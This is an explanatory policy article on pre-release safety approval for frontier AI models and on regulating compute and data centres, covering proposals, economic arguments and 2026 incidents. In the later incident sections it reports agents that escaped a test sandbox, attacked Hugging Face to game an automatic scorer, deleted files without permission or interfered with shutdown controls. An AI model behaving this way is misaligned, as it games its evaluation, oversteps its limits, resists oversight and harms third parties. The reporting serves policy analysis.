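# Safety Approval Before AI Models Are Released, and Regulation of Computing Power and Data Centres

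## What the two proposals ask for and where they came from

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model that is among the most capable at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023, companies, researchers and legislators have put forward two proposals for governing such models, often together. Under the first, an approval requirement, a developer would have to pass a safety review before releasing a frontier model, much as a drug company must before selling a new medicine. Under the second, the state would regulate computing power, or "compute", through rules on the specialised chips that developers use to train and run their models, the data centres that house the chips and the companies that rent them out.

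Both proposals come in mild and severe versions. A mild compute rule requires anyone who owns a large group of chips to tell the government where the chips are, while a severe one stops all data centre construction.

### From chips to release

To build a frontier model, a developer needs thousands of specialised chips wired together into a cluster, usually inside one data centre. A few firms own enough chips, but most developers rent them. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the rental market outside China at the time.

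The cluster then trains the model. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what output it produces for a given input. During training, the cluster runs text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights a little each time, so that the model gets better at predicting, say, the next word. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. It is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one calculation on numbers in the format computers typically use for fractions and decimals.

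The best-known legal threshold is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second would need a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach it. In practice it would take longer, because clusters do not run at their theoretical maximum.

After the main training run, developers refine the model, for instance by having people rate its answers. They also run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluation might test whether the model can find and exploit software flaws, or whether it gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon. In red-teaming, a common form of evaluation, testers play the attacker and try to draw out behaviour the developer wants to prevent.

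By this time the company may already be using the model itself to write code or do research. This internal deployment can start well before anyone outside sees the model, which complicates any rule that applies only at release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that internal use and small-scale testing blur the line between developing a model and deploying it, and that a thief can copy the weights before release.

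Companies release models in two ways. Most often, a company keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access, so it can later add safeguards, cut off an abusive customer or withdraw the model. Alternatively, it publishes the weights. Anyone can then download this open-weight model, run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies.

Running a trained model also takes compute. Producing one answer takes almost no compute compared with a training run, but models produce so many answers that by early 2024 most AI compute was already used to run models, according to Sastry and colleagues.

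The approval proposal would apply when a developer releases a model, and in stricter versions also before internal deployment or before training starts. The compute proposal would apply when someone buys chips, builds a data centre or rents a large cluster. For rentals, the state could require the cloud company to verify who the customer is, or require a report of any very large training run.

### Why the proposals come as a pair

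Compute is the input to AI models that governments can most easily control. Algorithms, data and the weights of a finished model can cross borders in seconds, but chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues argue that this gives governments four advantages. Large clusters are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. Manufacturers can refuse to sell chips and cloud companies can refuse to rent them, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Officials can count chips and work out how large a training run they would support. Finally, a few companies dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the production of the machines that print chips.

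Regulators cannot tell what a model can do from the chips used to train it, so somebody has to test the model. Sastry and colleagues accept that training compute is only a rough proxy for ability, and that lawmakers would have to keep adjusting any threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The obvious deadline for testing is release, when the risk reaches the public because access expands from the developer's staff and chosen testers to millions of strangers. For an open-weight model, release is also the last point at which refusing approval would have any effect.

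A release rule works only if the regulator knows who is training frontier models, and a developer could avoid review by keeping quiet. Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy paper of May 2023, asked for licences for the most capable models and said that enforcing them would mean licensing data centres too, which it called "an effective control point". The paper borrowed the mechanism from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to verify who their clients are and watch for suspicious transactions. The operator of a licensed data centre would likewise know whose model it was hosting, and might report any use of compute that looked like a large training run, so that a regulator could check whether the developer had a licence.

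Even together, the two rules leave gaps. A small, specialised model for designing toxins might need little compute and would not count as a frontier model, so it could escape both. A model can also cause harm before release if it is stolen or deployed internally. Because so much compute serves ordinary customers, a heavy-handed rule on data centres would mostly restrict harmless activity. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend excluding small-scale computing, and they disagree among themselves about which of the stronger controls, if any, would be desirable. Neither proposal depends on the other, so a state could require approval for every frontier model without regulating data centres.

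### Four strengths of rule

People who say they favour regulation may want very different things, so it helps to sort rules by how much they require developers to do.

The weakest kind of requirement obliges the developer to publish information, such as its safety procedures and test results, so officials learn only what the public learns. The next strongest requires notifying a regulator, often in confidence, that a training run is planned or that a computing cluster exists. The government then knows more than the public, but it still relies on the developer's account of what the model can do. The third kind requires the developer to submit the model to outside examiners before release, but the developer may release it even if they find something alarming.

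Only the fourth kind, an approval requirement, makes it unlawful to release a model until someone else agrees. A slow licensing office therefore delays the release, whereas a model can come out on schedule if a slow reviewer has no veto. A halfway arrangement is a power to block, under which the government can stop a particular release but most models need no permission.

Drugs belong at the fourth level, because a company may sell a new drug only after it has been tested and the regulator has approved it. Aircraft also belong there, and control starts earlier, since in the United States even an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before test flights. Nuclear plants need permission both to be built and to run, so they are the closest parallel to a data centre licence.

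### From licensing to transparency and back

The first prominent proposals were for licensing, the strongest kind of rule. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, told a Senate subcommittee that an American or global agency should license the most powerful AI systems (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). He wanted licensing to cover both the development and the release of models. He said the senators could decide which models to cover by computing power (a compute threshold), but he preferred a measured level of ability (a capability threshold). The Washington Times (2023) reported that Altman was reluctant to explain which abilities worried him when Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him. Specifying those abilities has remained somewhat difficult. Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner, endorsed his call within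 days and suggested starting with a compute threshold, as the best option then available, and replacing it soon.

That July, Anderljung and colleagues published the fullest early account of the idea. The 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. They called for safety standards, a way for regulators to see what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. The options for securing compliance included voluntary certification, an authority that could fine offenders and, most demanding of all, licensing. They thought self-regulation would probably not be enough, but they reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and warned that requiring it for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

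They argued for licensing development as well as release because a model could be stolen or used internally before it was released. They acknowledged that nobody yet had a robust set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and a licence does little if the examiner does not know what to test for. Others objected that licensing would shut out competitors and concentrate power, or let the regulated companies capture their regulator. Some also noted that several companies asking for licences were already leading the field.

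What the United States actually adopted was a duty to notify. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, what the order termed dual-use foundation models. These were large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. Until the department settled on its own technical criteria, the duty applied above these lines:

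| What the order covered | Interim threshold | What the company had to report |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations in training | Training plans, who held the weights, security measures, red-team results |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | The same |
| Computing clusters | Capacity of 10^20 operations a second at one site, with fast links between machines | Existence, location and total computing power |

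The order also directed the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. One section of the order therefore contained weak forms of both proposals.

Sastry and colleagues noted that no publicly known model had passed the 10^26 line by February 2024, so the threshold was set with future models in mind. The order's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, limited what it could do. The Act is a law for preparing American industry to support national defence, and the order relied on its power to gather information for studies of industry. Officials could demand answers, but the reporting scheme gave them no means of refusing a model. The department sent a compulsory survey to developers on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed making the reports quarterly and having companies include their plans for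 the following six months (Federal Register, 2024). According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the proposal kept the 10^26 line for models and counted only clusters with links of at least 300 gigabits a second, three times the speed in the order.

The rule was still a proposal when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The order was one of 78 executive actions he revoked that day in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Industry's tone also changed. Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 and asked for sensible regulation that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) compared with his call for a licensing agency two years earlier.

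State legislatures then passed the weakest kind of rule, transparency laws. California passed SB 53 and New York passed the RAISE Act, and Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, explains in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* why the company supported these laws and did not press for more at the time. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He argues that disclosure would supply the evidence for a better law later.

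By the time of the essay, Amodei thought the evidence existed. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so capable at hacking that the company restricted it to selected organisations. He now wanted compulsory testing by outsiders and a government power to block or reverse a release, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety. Anthropic published a legislative framework to match. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, judged that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would lock in its own position.

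The government had also acted, though it had not gone as far. Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to let agencies examine certain models before release and states that it creates no compulsory licence. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called even this a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. That July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presented Congress with a choice between keeping the review of models voluntary and requiring testing before release. The boldest proposal on computing power has been the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, a bill to halt the construction of data centres.

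## Deciding whether rules before release are justified

Companies can sell most products without prior approval. If a new ladder or accounting program harms a customer, the customer can sue. An approval requirement puts the safety check before release, so its supporters have to explain why lawsuits would not be enough for frontier models.

Supporters of rules before release begin with harm that nobody can undo. A developer cannot recall downloaded weights, stolen medical records or an engineered virus. Most of that harm would also fall on people other than the developer. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer the loss, while the developer has already collected its subscription fee. Competition also discourages extra care, because a company that spends three more months on testing gives its rivals that time to win its customers. Amodei (2026),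 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Finally, a court can make a company pay only what it has, so the threat of a lawsuit no longer makes the company more careful once the possible damage exceeds that amount.

These steps justify a review only when taken together. Irreversible harm alone would not be enough, because a company that expected to pay for all of the harm would have good reason to test thoroughly anyway.

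### When lawsuits are not enough

Economists studied this choice long before frontier AI. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared lawsuits with safety rules as ways of controlling the risk of accidents. He named four things that decide which works better: who knows more about the danger, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

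Frontier developers generally understand their models better than officials do, since they have the weights, the training records and the people who built the models. This mostly favours lawsuits over rules before release, because the threat of damages leaves each decision to the company, whereas an ill-informed reviewer may hold back a safe model or pass a dangerous one. Still, developers know less than one might expect. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. OpenAI took about a week to find out, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

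Developers might be unable to pay for the harm their models cause, which is a reason to favour rules before release. Amodei thinks a more capable group of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Smaller developers could not pay anything near that amount. The largest could on paper. In January 2026, the Transformer newsletter's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $730 billion. But such a valuation rests on expected future earnings, which would shrink quickly after a disaster.

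Victims of cyberattacks would also struggle to sue, because they rarely know which model the attacker used, if any. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and only on 20 July found evidence that its own agents were responsible. If the attacker uses an open-weight model, the developer may have no record of the attack.

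Lawsuits also have lower running costs, because courts have work to do only after something goes wrong, whereas a reviewer must examine every covered model, including the harmless ones. There are few frontier developers, so there are fewer reviews to do, but each review needs specialists who are hard to find.

Whether rules before release are justified depends on the harm. Someone who loses money through a chatbot's bad tax advice knows whom to sue, and the developer can afford to pay. After a pandemic, victims probably wouldn't know whom to sue, and the developer probably couldn't afford to compensate them. This is a good reason to confine release review to a few catastrophic dangers, as Amodei does in his June essay. He would have outsiders test whether a model could help with hacking or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate research that could make the other dangers arrive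 sooner.

A government can use both rules and lawsuits. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) uses a formal model to show that rules go wrong because the regulator lacks knowledge, and that lawsuits go wrong because some of those who cause harm escape being sued or cannot pay. Either tool can work better than the other, but using both generally works better than using one. A developer whose model passes a review should therefore normally remain open to lawsuits, since the reviewer may have missed something the developer knew.

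### What society can learn by waiting

Another economic argument is that even if a technology will probably do more good than harm, people might do well to adopt it slowly, so that they can find out whether it is dangerous before they depend on it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) shows when this is true.

Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back. They give the example of schools that adopt chatbots, find that they harm learning, and cannot get rid of them. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less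 likely.

If both technologies suit a sector equally well, the sector should switch when:

N − O > μ × λ × η × [ O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N) ]

The left side is the immediate gain, which is output with the new technology (N) minus output with the old (O). On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if so, and η is the probability that the sector would be stuck. The bracket adds the old output that a stuck sector could have returned to from then on and any damage in excess of the new technology's output. Damage is δ times new output, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the two technologies.

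Acemoglu and Lensman then worked through an example with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also wanted to count lesser harms. They assumed that any disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and that half the sectors using the new technology would then be unable to switch back to the old one. Damage ranged from one to five times a sector's output. With growth of 2.6 per cent a year for the new technology and 2 per cent for the old, the best path took about 40 years to bring the new technology to every sector. The formula implies that even the safest sector should wait about 18 years, by which time the chance of disaster has fallen to roughly 9 per cent.

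When they raised the new technology's growth to 3.8 per cent, the best adoption path took almost 60 years. Faster growth favours slower adoption here because the damage grows along with the technology, while a short delay gives up little compared with the much richer future that follows. This holds only when damage is large. If damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, although still gradually.

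The case for waiting depends on irreversibility. If η is zero, so that every sector can switch back, the right side of the formula disappears and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it produces more than the old one. The case also depends on people learning about the danger while they wait. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology, but they acknowledge that early use might speed up learning, in which case it could be better to experiment in a few sectors. AI seems to fit both cases, since developers can measure some hacking ability in a laboratory, but some failures appear only when many agents run for a long time.

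The model also shows that companies left alone would adopt the technology too early, because they ignore part of the damage. The most harmful uses may even come first, because they can be profitable. For example, disinformation can be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A government could correct this with a tax on each sector. If it can tell which sectors are the most dangerous, it could instead bar them from using the technology until it knows more.

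None of this shows that a particular release review is worthwhile. The economic model describes how an economy takes up a technology over decades, while a review might delay one AI model for weeks or months, and the losses from that delay need to be calculated separately. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions because nobody knows the true values of the numbers used in their model. They add that if rules can prevent misuse, faster adoption may be best.

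### What a review could have prevented in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example of a danger that a developer found before general release. Under its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave the model to a group of large technology companies and financial institutions so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. *The Making of a Mythos*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, calls this reasoning defensible on the surface. Shehzad Charania of the British intelligence agency GCHQ agreed that the danger was real, explaining in the law firm Skadden's podcast *Mythos Glasswing and the View From the UK GCHQ* (2026) that frontier AI was increasing the speed and scale at which people could find software flaws.

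A release review would probably have led to the same restriction, but Anthropic had already held the model back without one. A legal requirement would make a difference only if a less careful company built something comparable. The Mythos case shows that testers can find at least one serious danger in time, as any review requires, but it does not show that a legal requirement was necessary.

The Hugging Face incident, by contrast, began while OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, some of which may have been unsolvable. The agents got out of their test environment, reached the internet and attacked outside systems. Forlini reports that OpenAI later asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.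 The agents already knew how to fake answers to the problems. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting the fakes.

According to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, 95 per cent of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. A review at release therefore could not have stopped them. OpenAI itself had better chances to stop them. One of its teams noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, and two more warnings followed before the attack peaked in mid-July.

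The attack began during an evaluation of hacking ability, the sort of test a reviewer would want to see. A law that requires more such tests but not secure places to run them could cause more accidents of this kind. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, concludes that safeguards must also cover risky uses out of public view. A California bill described in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) would require developers to assess severe threats before internal use.

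Some experts thought the press had exaggerated. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said that the agent had not gone rogue and had basically cheated at its task. That fairly describes the motive, but an outside company was still broken into. Klonick (2026) worries in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the breach will steer regulators towards the wrong fixes. An approval requirement that applied only at release would have been the wrong fix for this incident.

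Nobody was hurt, and Amodei accepts that the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within six to twelve months an equally ill-behaved but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet. This is a forecast from the head of a competing developer, and the incident cannot confirm it. He also acknowledges similar, less severe incidents elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic.

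A release review might be more useful against agents that misbehave in ordinary use. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including some in which agents deleted files without permission or interfered with shutdown controls. Evaluators can test for both behaviours before release, but agents may behave differently once customers connect them to real systems.

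People deliberately used AI to carry out the attacks of autumn 2026. Mawson cites a September report by Anthropic, which found that AI was acting more autonomously in cyberattacks, with groups of agents scouting targets, breaking in and stealing data. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models.

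A review of new frontier models would have prevented few of these attacks. To keep the open models from attackers, reviewers would have had to block them, including those published abroad, before anyone published the weights. To address resold access, a developer has to check its customers after release. The agency also judged that the attacks used existing methods, made faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

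### Resilience instead of restriction

That judgement fits the best-known case against restricting models. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set it out in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think AI will most likely transform society over decades, which would give governments time to respond to problems as they appeared. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

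Their alternative is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm from any source. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, lists the kinds of policy they propose. Some protect democratic institutions and civil society, and some build the technical and political skills needed for good defences. Others would help however AI develops, or make sense on the assumption that people stay in control of it. They also want governments to fund research into the risks and monitor them, so that later decisions rest on better evidence.

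Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They consider nonproliferation infeasible and probably counterproductive. In a 2026 sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they call it brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If one comparable model leaks, or a developer in another country publishes one, the restriction protects nobody. Resilience would still help, because a hospital that has repaired its software is safer whichever model an attacker uses.

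The sequel, as quoted by Stephen Downes, describes extraordinary intervention as restricting activity because of anticipated harm, limiting the freedom of people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypassing the normal processes of government. An approval requirement has the first feature, but so do drug licensing and aircraft certification, which few people want to abolish. The requirement has the second feature if the anticipated harm is a criminal misusing the model, but hardly if it is the developer's own agents attacking someone. It would not have the third if a legislature passed it in the ordinary way.

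Resilience is harder to organise than a release rule for a few developers because it depends on hospitals, banks, water companies and thousands of others, some of which have put off basic repairs for years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. They say this is because the federal government is slow and rigid, and because burdens on AI companies are easier to justify than burdens on society at large. They expect harsher and less effective restrictions to follow if governments do not invest soon.

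Other critics reject the forecast. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this does not make AI a normal technology. It concedes that the policy advice may still be right for another reason, because defenders must not slow down while their adversaries speed up. A reviewer in the legal journal Jotwell thinks the argument does not extend to laws against the harms of today's AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

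Much depends on how quickly defenders can repair the weakness. An organisation can often install a software patch within days, so the case for resilience against hacking is strong. Nobody can immunise people against a new disease that fast, and even the unusually quick COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year. We can learn little about biological dangers from the incidents of 2026, because nearly all of them involved computers. Where repair is possible but takes time, the two approaches can work together, as when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to chosen users, who spent the time fixing software.

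### Transparency before binding rules

Some people accept that binding rules may be necessary but would start with disclosure. Amodei took this position until 2026, and his June essay gives two general reasons for such caution. Regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated costs and benefits. They also face the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Disclosure rules are supposed to help with both problems, because they produce evidence and are light enough to change later.

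Transformer objected that this plan did not fit Amodei's own timetable. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but California did not pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025. Amodei expected extremely powerful AI within one or two years, so there was little reason to think legislators could gather evidence and then pass a stricter law in time. Amodei moved to binding tests that June, but people who expect slower progress can still argue for gathering evidence first, because they have more time to do it.

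The existing rules also produce little evidence, as the summer of 2026 showed. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. OpenAI did inform the European Union's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Institute for Law & AI) cites assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for similar events. The US federal government's tests of models' hacking ability, finalised that August, are voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

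OpenAI also decided who would investigate the attack and what they could examine. According to Jackson and Ford, three outside researchers had six days to study more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million message-board entries. They had no access to the unreleased model that had powered most of the agents, and they needed another OpenAI model, which was also involved in the attack, to get through the material.

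A supporter of transparency could reasonably answer that governments should fix this first, by making companies report serious incidents and open their records to independent investigators. The public would have learned more about the Hugging Face attack from such rules than from a release review. The rules would be less useful if the first disaster were irreversible, because the report would come after the damage.

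Whether or not rules before release are justified, a government needs people who can test models and understand what developers report. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing transformative AI, argues for building that capacity now, because regulating early on poor information can entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave no chance to govern at all. Trained staff could run voluntary tests this year and compulsory ones later. If an agency starts hiring only after a catastrophe, it will have nobody to apply the law.

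## Release reviews that already exist

Officials in several countries already examine AI models before the public can use them. American and British testers examine models by agreement with the developers. China requires the operator of a public chatbot to pass a security assessment first, but its examiners look mainly for forbidden content and much less at whether the chatbot would help someone with hacking or biological weapons. The European Union and three American states impose duties on developers but let them release models without prior approval.

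### The American order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409 deals with one danger, hacking. Section 3 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. The agencies also had to choose the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", since the order doesn't specify a 'score' or amount of training compute. Three bodies lead the work: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian government networks. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides whether a model qualifies.

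A developer can ask the government while still developing a model whether the model will qualify. If it does, the developer can give the agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The 30 days therefore end when the first outside companies get the model, which may be well before the public does. The agencies must keep what they learn confidential, protect the developer's intellectual property and guard against leaks by their own staff.

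The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. These partners get the model early so they can find and fix weaknesses in important systems, much as Anthropic's chosen users did with Mythos Preview. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The order sets out no consequences for a model that does badly in the tests. Officials may share their assessment with the developer, but section 3 gives them no power to hold the model back. It also states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models. This disclaimer applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws, and one of those powers was used to stop a model ten days later.

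The Congressional Research Service points out that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Companies that take part may face probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-team results. The agencies would then hold sensitive details that hackers might want to steal.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models for testing before and after release. The agreements did not cover other frontier developers and did not require anyone to tell the public about the tests.

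### How a voluntary review came to bind

The government restricted two companies' models in June 2026, before the framework that the order called for was ready.

Anthropic was the first company affected. On 12 June it received an export control directive, an order that restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all customers.

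The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It considered the flaw minor because the demonstration it saw had revealed only a few simple, already known software weaknesses. In the weeks before launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards. That testing did not protect Anthropic afterwards, because nobody had made a formal decision that the company could rely on. An approval requirement would have produced such a decision, although a regulator would presumably keep the right to reopen it when new evidence appeared.

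The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious use it found, to search for security risks and fix them, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), though no law required such approval.

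On 24 June, while Anthropic's models were still restricted, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the government wanted the company's next model, GPT-5.6, to go first to a short list of trusted partners. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, traces the request to conversations with two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy. She describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

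OpenAI began the preview two days later. It confirmed in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited access at the government's request and had shared the partners' names with officials. It objected to making this the long-term default, saying that such a process kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer systems. It agreed to the limits because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release and hoped to help design a repeatable process for later models.

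The model had not reached the highest level of danger by OpenAI's own measure. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, found flaws in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers and found some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself under the conditions tested. OpenAI acknowledged that no benchmark covers every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, so officials had some reason to want to examine the model themselves.

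About 20 partners had access during the preview, according to Quartz (2026). The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Altman described the exchange as collaborative, with reviewers raising concerns and OpenAI dealing with them. He named Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as the officials involved. The administration then approved a general release, which began on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview started.

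OpenAI could formally have refused, but it had just watched the government shut down a competitor's best models in one evening. A company in that position would expect a refusal to do it more harm than a short delay, particularly if it needed officials' goodwill for its next model. OpenAI was also discussing a possible government shareholding at the time. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the arrangement a system of soft compliance. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports her view that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

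The GPT-5.6 review therefore worked much like an approval requirement, but it was less predictable because OpenAI had no published standard to meet, no fixed deadline for an answer and no route of appeal. These gaps can also hurt the government, since officials who rely on pressure may fail to sway a company with less to lose.

### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. Rozen (2026) adds in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official did not immediately explain which measures the government would use or how it would report results.

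*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished. There is a good argument for keeping some test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on them and an attacker might learn which weaknesses worry the government. These reasons don't apply to the procedure. An applicant for a drug licence knows which documents to send and which office will decide, even though it cannot control the result.

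OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft. On 4 August more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went to the White House to go through the framework. 高 reports that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so the text may not have been final. Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick led the work jointly, and the White House had not put one department in charge.

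*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, who said it would concentrate on the leading American models and exempt open-weight ones. This would exempt the releases that nobody can reverse. One defence is that open models were less capable than the best closed ones at the time, but that gap may not last. A voluntary American process could not reach Chinese developers, with or without the exemption.

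Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it used to judge models and what justified the restrictions on Anthropic. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), a coalition from the left and the right later called for the rules to be published, and the preview largely left out open-source developers. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the rules. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that without published criteria for choosing trusted partners, it is impossible to assess properly whether an organisation is eligible. It also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it.

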